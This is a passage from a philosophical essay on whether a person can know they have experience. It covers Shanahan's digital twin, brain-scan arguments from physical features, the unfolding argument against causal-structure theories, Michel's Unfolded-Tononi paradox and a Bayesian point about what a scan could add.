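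Shanahan thinks functionalism has the same problem, because people have no more access to the functional organization of their brains than to their Φ. This is true, but functionalism rules out an unconscious twin, so a functionalist does not have to explain why people are better placed than such a twin to know whether they are conscious. A functionalist still has to answer Dretske's question.

Shanahan's solution is to deny that "I am conscious" states something a person could know or fail to know. He compares it to a magician who steps out of a box with open arms and shouts "Ta da!" The magician is presenting himself, and it would make no sense to shout back "Prove it!" Shanahan admits that some apparent expressions of consciousness are not genuine, such as "I am conscious" coming from a mannequin with a speech synthesizer in its head. In difficult cases, he thinks we should examine the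 system and, above all, interact with it until we settle on an attitude toward it.

This is sensible advice about how to treat the twin. Anyone who spent time with him would probably come to treat him as conscious, since he would be just as good company as Tononi. The advice is less helpful to someone alone, wondering whether they have experience. They are not presenting themselves to anyone, and the thought that they have experience seems capable of being true or false. Shanahan could reply that it only seems so, but then he would have to explain why a thought with no content seems more certain than any other.

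## Whether examining your own brain could settle the matter

The brain scan in Shanahan's story was bad news for the digital twin, because it showed that a computer was producing everything he said. A scan of the real Tononi would show billions of active neurons with dense feedback between them. A hardware-level theorist might see an answer to the sceptic here. Suppose that experience depends on some physical feature, H, such as living cells or a high Φ. A person could then reason as follows:

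1. Every unconscious duplicate of a person lacks H.
2. A scan shows that my brain has H.
3. So I am not an unconscious duplicate.

Only theories that tie experience to the brain's hardware support arguing from a brain scan that you have experience. Scans couldn't distinguish you from an unconscious physical duplicate, because the duplicate would pass every scan you pass. Functionalists don't need the argument, because they think there are no unconscious functional duplicates. The argument relies on ordinary evidence, as Block did when he cited psychology experiments against the suggestion that he worked by lookup table.

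### What the scan would have to find

Hardware-level theorists usually argue that H is necessary for experience, which would rule out experience in systems that lack H. But the argument above needs a different claim, that anything which has H and otherwise works like a person has experience. If experience requires living cells, it may also require something else, and a person could have the cells but lack the rest.

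The evidence that H is necessary also comes mostly from humans. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that many biological features are necessary for *human* consciousness. But the brain also relies on biological features to add whole numbers, and calculators add without them. Every conscious system we know of is biological, but they all live on Earth too, and nobody infers from this that consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

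Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a certain causal structure, so anything with that structure has the experience. However, nobody can calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, for a whole brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* explains that the number of states, subsystems and possible divisions grows exponentially with the size of the system, so theorists typically work with networks of three to six units. Six on-off units have 64 possible states, and each further unit doubles the number. Researchers can apply rougher measures to a living brain, but they trust these measures because the results agree with what people say about when they were conscious.

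### Simulated neurons

A robot with a computer in its head would fail the scan, but a simulated person in a simulated world could pass it. The scanners in that world would show simulated neurons connected just as a person's neurons are, and the simulated person would conclude that they were not a computer. Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, compares such a simulation to Descartes's evil demon.

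The same doubt applies to any scan. A doctor who sees a broken bone on an X-ray might also be living in a simulation, and most of us would still say the doctor knows the bone is broken. If such simulations are a remote enough possibility, people can learn from a scan what their brains are made of. But they would then need a scanner to know that they have experience. Michel finds it puzzling that someone might have to check their own brain's architecture to know for sure that they were conscious. It is odd, since people presumably knew they were in pain long before anyone had seen a neuron.

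### The unfolding argument

A scan for H is useful only if someone has already found out that H matters, and researchers find this out by comparing brain activity with what people report experiencing. For example, they flash an arrow on a screen and follow it so quickly with another shape that people say they never saw the arrow. In some vision experiments, feedback from higher visual areas increased activity in lower ones when subjects saw a figure, but not when another image masked the figure or the subjects were under anesthesia. Supporters of recurrent processing theory conclude that feedback makes visual processing conscious.

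In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues argue that no such result could support a theory of this kind. They start from a theorem that, for any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network (one in which signals only run forward) that matches its outputs as closely as one likes.

Suppose a device watches a lamp that flashes at most once per second, and after three seconds reports whether the number of flashes was odd or even. One design has a single unit that feeds its state back into itself, starting at "even" and switching each time the lamp flashes. Another has three units in a row, one for each second. Each unit takes the state of the unit before it, switches it if the lamp flashes during its own second, and passes the result on. No signal returns to an earlier unit, but both designs give the same answer for all eight possible sequences of flashes. The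 second design "unfolds" the first by using three units once each instead of one unit three times. Unfolding usually takes many more units, and Doerig and colleagues think brains have feedback because they have to fit inside a skull.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experiments on experience rely on physical measurements, and ultimately on what subjects report.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be a feedforward network with the same outputs for the same inputs.
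3. No experiment can distinguish the two networks without looking inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates experience, because they are trying to find out which kind does.
5. So a theory that ties experience to feedback is false if feedforward networks can have experience, and beyond scientific testing if its defenders insist that they cannot.

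Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says that they hear the rain and enjoy the sound. Doerig and colleagues also describe a way to raise a system's Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, without changing what the system does. An engineer adds a component with high Φ, followed by a feedforward part that reverses the component's effect on the signal. By choosing the component carefully, the engineer could build a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to the theory, it is experiencing the smell of ham.

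Some philosophers dismiss zombies as impossible, but Doerig and colleagues correctly point out that nobody can dismiss unfolded networks this way, because their existence follows from mathematics. But the mathematics guarantees only that the outputs match, so an unfolded brain is a behavioral duplicate, like Block's lookup table. The sceptic needs a duplicate that judges that it is in pain, and matching outputs don't show that an unfolded brain does.

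### A theorist without feedback

Michel assumes that unfolding preserves judgments as well as reports, because forming a belief about one's own experience is also a psychological function. He imagines a world of intelligent creatures with purely feedforward brains. One of them, Unfolded-Tononi, is certain that his experience exists and develops integrated information theory from that certainty. He then examines his brain, finds no feedback, and accepts that he has never had an experience. He keeps the theory but rejects the belief he built it on, whereas Shanahan's twin kept his belief that he was conscious and gave up his objection to functionalism.

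Michel argues that the theory therefore refutes itself. It starts from the claim that each of us can be immediately certain of our own experience, but if the theory is true, an unfolded creature could be just as certain and be wrong. Michel's conclusion seems too quick, because Unfolded-Tononi has refuted only his own starting point, which was false. The real Tononi's starting point may still be true, and he may have evidence for it that Unfolded-Tononi lacks. Michel doubts that acquaintance could provide this evidence, because a zombie could be equally certain of being acquainted with its experience. But the zombie's certainty does not show that the person lacks acquaintance.

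Michel also describes an "unfolding machine" that, at random, either unfolds the brain of whoever steps inside or does nothing. You come out with the same beliefs either way and cannot check your brain. Michel concludes that you could not know whether you were still conscious. An acquaintance theorist would say that if you came out with a headache, you could know that the machine had done nothing.

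Both stories assume that an unfolded brain has a person's beliefs. Using a neuron-by-neuron simulation instead avoids this assumption, and Herzog, Schurger and Doerig later gave a version of their argument in which such a simulation controls a robot. Hoel (2026) reports another limit on unfolding in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, which is that a fixed feedforward network cannot stand in for every network with feedback that keeps learning. A simulation avoids this limit too, because it could keep learning as the brain does.

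### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if experience depends on causal structure, it has no effects and is completely dissociated from anything one can measure, which they call "dissociative epiphenomenalism." In a passage that Michel quotes, they suggest that all of us might be smelling coffee all the time without being able to say so. If so, nobody could trust reports of experience. But integrated information theory rests on features that its creators found by examining their own experience, and Herzog and colleagues count these findings as reports too. They conclude that anyone who accepts the theory has to reject its foundations.

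If this is right, the scan argument fails. The more closely experience depends on H rather than on what the brain does with its signals, the less reason we have for trusting the reports that led people to H.

However, Herzog and colleagues rely on the same step that Block criticized in Shoemaker. The fact that an engineer could build a robot whose reports are unrelated to its experience does not show that a person's reports are unrelated to theirs, just as a drinks machine without water does not show that water does nothing in a machine that has it. A human brain does not contain one component that produces the experience of smelling coffee and another that cancels its effects. Doerig and colleagues themselves expect Φ to be a good marker of consciousness in humans, because high Φ helps a brain combine information efficiently. A defender of integrated information theory can therefore say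 that human reports are reliable, although the same words from a differently built system would not be.

They still have to explain how anyone knows human reports are reliable. The unfolding argument is strongest here, because a population with feedforward brains would have given researchers the same reports.

### When reports count as evidence

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, object that the unfolding argument would rule out functionalism too. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, just as different networks can. For example, an algorithm that adds seven to a number and then subtracts seven gives the same result as one that skips both steps. If outputs are the only evidence, researchers cannot find out which algorithm or which wiring matters for experience.

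Kleiner had made a similar objection using global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. A lookup table could give the same outputs as a system with a workspace without having one. Herzog and colleagues replied that the table has a workspace too if a workspace is defined by its function. Usher and colleagues answer that the table and the workspace are different algorithms, and that treating them as equivalent because their outputs match is behaviorism. Usher and colleagues seem right, because a machine that only searches a list does not make information available to other processes.

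Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalized the problem into a dilemma. To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from data about a system's insides with the experience they infer from reports. If the prediction and the inference can vary independently, replacing the system with one that has different insides but gives the same reports would change only the prediction, so the theory is false before anyone has done an experiment. If the prediction instead depends strictly on the reports, the two can never disagree, and no experiment could show that the theory is wrong. Hoel calls such theories trivial.

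Functionalists therefore cannot use the unfolding argument against hardware-level theories without risking their own. Because the argument threatens both kinds of theory, it is harder to learn from people's reports what a brain scan should look for, whether that is a physical feature or an algorithm.

Usher and colleagues reject the assumption behind the dilemma, that a report is equally good evidence whatever system produced it. They trust a report only if there is no reason to suspect the speaker of lying, the mechanisms that connect experience with speech are working reliably, and the system is similar to us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot is not similar enough to us, so its reports do not count against a theory based on human brains. The theory then supports fewer conclusions about robots, and Usher and colleagues are willing to restrict it to humans for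 now.

Usher and colleagues also follow Kleiner in rejecting the premise that rules out brain measurements as evidence from the start. Suppose a theory predicts that disrupting feedback in one area of the brain will change what someone experiences. Researchers could use a magnetic pulse to disrupt that feedback in their own brains and notice whether anything felt different. The test is not circular, because they could interpret the result without assuming the theory. One might object that a fair test would replace the feedback with a feedforward circuit that did the same job. Usher and colleagues answer that this objection matters only for a theory about all possible systems, not for one about humans.

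The test is not circular, but it would not favor hardware-level theories over functionalism. A pulse that disrupts feedback also disrupts the processing it carries out, so both kinds of theory could predict a change in experience. The test also assumes that the researchers can tell when their own experience changes. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, but it is what someone who doubts that they have experience wants to establish.

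Larissa Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, makes the assumption explicit. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* repeats her earlier objection that the unfolding argument ignores how first-person experience can validate reports in healthy adults. When someone says that they see red, they can check this against the red they see. The substitute has no experience to check its report against, even if it claims to have checked. On this view, a theory that starts from experience is not circular, because its starting point has support that does not come from the theory.

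This is a good reply to Herzog and colleagues if people have that kind of access to their experience. It does not help the scan argument, because anyone who can check a report against their experience already knows they have experience.

### What biology would have to add

These replies concern theories about causal structure, but biological naturalists face the same questions. Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two forms of biological naturalism, Type A and Type B. On Type A, which allows unconscious functional duplicates, biology matters for consciousness even though it adds no ability to process information. On Type B, biology matters because it adds such an ability.

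A patient who insisted that nothing had changed after a chip replaced part of their brain would be a problem for Type A, and Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are getting closer to this. Researchers have produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient by putting electrodes in the visual cortex, and they know this from the patient's reports. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, a Type A theorist must always doubt such reports because the implant is not biological.

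The implant is less of a problem for Type A than the chip. Its electrodes stimulate living neurons, much as signals from the eyes would have done, and a theorist can say that those neurons produce the experience. The chip replaces the neurons. A scan would show that the chip is there, but not whether it has removed any experience. Finding that out would require evidence for Type A, which Klatzmann and Doerig think no experiment could provide. They accept that Type A might still be true, but a person who reasons from "my brain is alive" to "I have experience" would then be relying on a principle they could not test.

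Type B implies that no conventional computer can be an exact functional duplicate of a person, so the sceptic can no longer cite one as an example of something with a person's inner organization but no experience. Type B is also compatible with computational functionalism, because experience may require certain computations that only living things can carry out. In that case, anything that carried them out would have experience, and Type B would answer the sceptic about functional duplicates in the same way functionalism does.

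But the sceptic does not need an exact duplicate. A machine that worked a little differently from any person could still judge that it was in pain, for much the same reasons as people do. For example, even if a digital computer cannot exactly follow the brain's chaotic activity, it may reproduce the general pattern, as climate models do with the weather. A simulated person's thoughts might soon differ from the original's, but the simulated person might still be convinced that they had experience. Type B removes this worry only if the ability that biology adds is necessary both for having experience and for judging that one has it.

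Nobody has identified such an ability. Klatzmann and Doerig say that a Type B theorist must find something unique to biology that also matters for consciousness. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine the signals that reach their different branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the relevant part of this. Other features of living tissue may be very hard to build into machines, but nobody has shown that those features matter for consciousness. Some theorists appeal to autopoiesis, the way a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that this view becomes Type A again unless the theorist can say what autopoiesis enables an organism to do.

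### Using introspection to check introspection

Suppose someone has a brain scan to find out whether they have experience. If they can already know this by introspection, they do not need the scan. If they cannot, the scan cannot give them this knowledge, because the evidence that H matters came from people's introspective reports. Their own introspection is no worse than anyone else's, so if it cannot be trusted, neither can that evidence.

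A brain scan can still address a more limited doubt. Suppose scientists have established over many years that a feature of the brain, H, goes with experience, and you then walk out of Michel's unfolding machine. You have a special reason to distrust your own judgment, but no reason to distrust the people in the earlier studies. If the scan finds H, it supports the view that you are still conscious, because you are relying on other people's introspection and not your own. The sceptic doubts everyone's introspection at once, which leaves nothing comparable to rely on.

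It also matters what the person would conclude if the scan did *not* find H. Someone's confidence before a test should equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how probable they think each result is. Suppose a person is 99% confident that they have experience and thinks there is a 90% chance that the scan will find H. If they would remain 99% confident even if it did not, then their confidence after a good result, *x*, must satisfy:

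0.99 = 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.99

This gives *x* = 0.99, so a good result would not make them any more confident. If a bad result would lower their confidence to 95%, a good one would raise it to about 99.4%. The scan can therefore reassure only someone who would doubt their own experience after a bad result. Most people who learned that they lacked H would conclude that H was not necessary for experience, so for them the scan tests the theory. Tononi and Koch were absolutely certain that they were conscious, so a scan could not make them more certain.

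People also use perception to check perception. To test their eyesight, they look at an optician's chart and read the results. Hardly anyone thinks this prevents them from knowing how well they see, so the circularity is not by itself a reason to think introspection fails. Science often relies on a source of evidence that it later improves. The makers of early thermometers had to start from what felt hot and cold, but people could later use thermometers to show that lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. A good theory of H might similarly show that someone was wrong to say they had not dreamed last night. But nobody would accept a thermometer if its readings implied that nothing had ever been warm, and it would be just as strange to accept a theory of H that implied nobody had ever felt anything.

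Neither introspection nor perception can rule out a complete and consistent error by checking itself. Suppose that computers without experience studied themselves as human scientists do. They would find some feature of their circuits that correlated with their reports of experience, decide that it was what mattered, and find it in every computer they scanned. They would get the same reassurance as conscious people. This doesn't make the circle worse for introspection than for perception, because people whom a demon deceived about the whole physical world would also do well on every eye test.

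The circle is therefore much the same in both cases, but doubting introspection leaves a person with less to fall back on. Someone who stops trusting their eyes can still describe how things look to them, while someone who stops trusting introspection has begun to doubt even that. A brain scan would only give them another picture to look at, and as Dretske pointed out about the boy doing somersaults, nothing in what a person sees is evidence that they see it.
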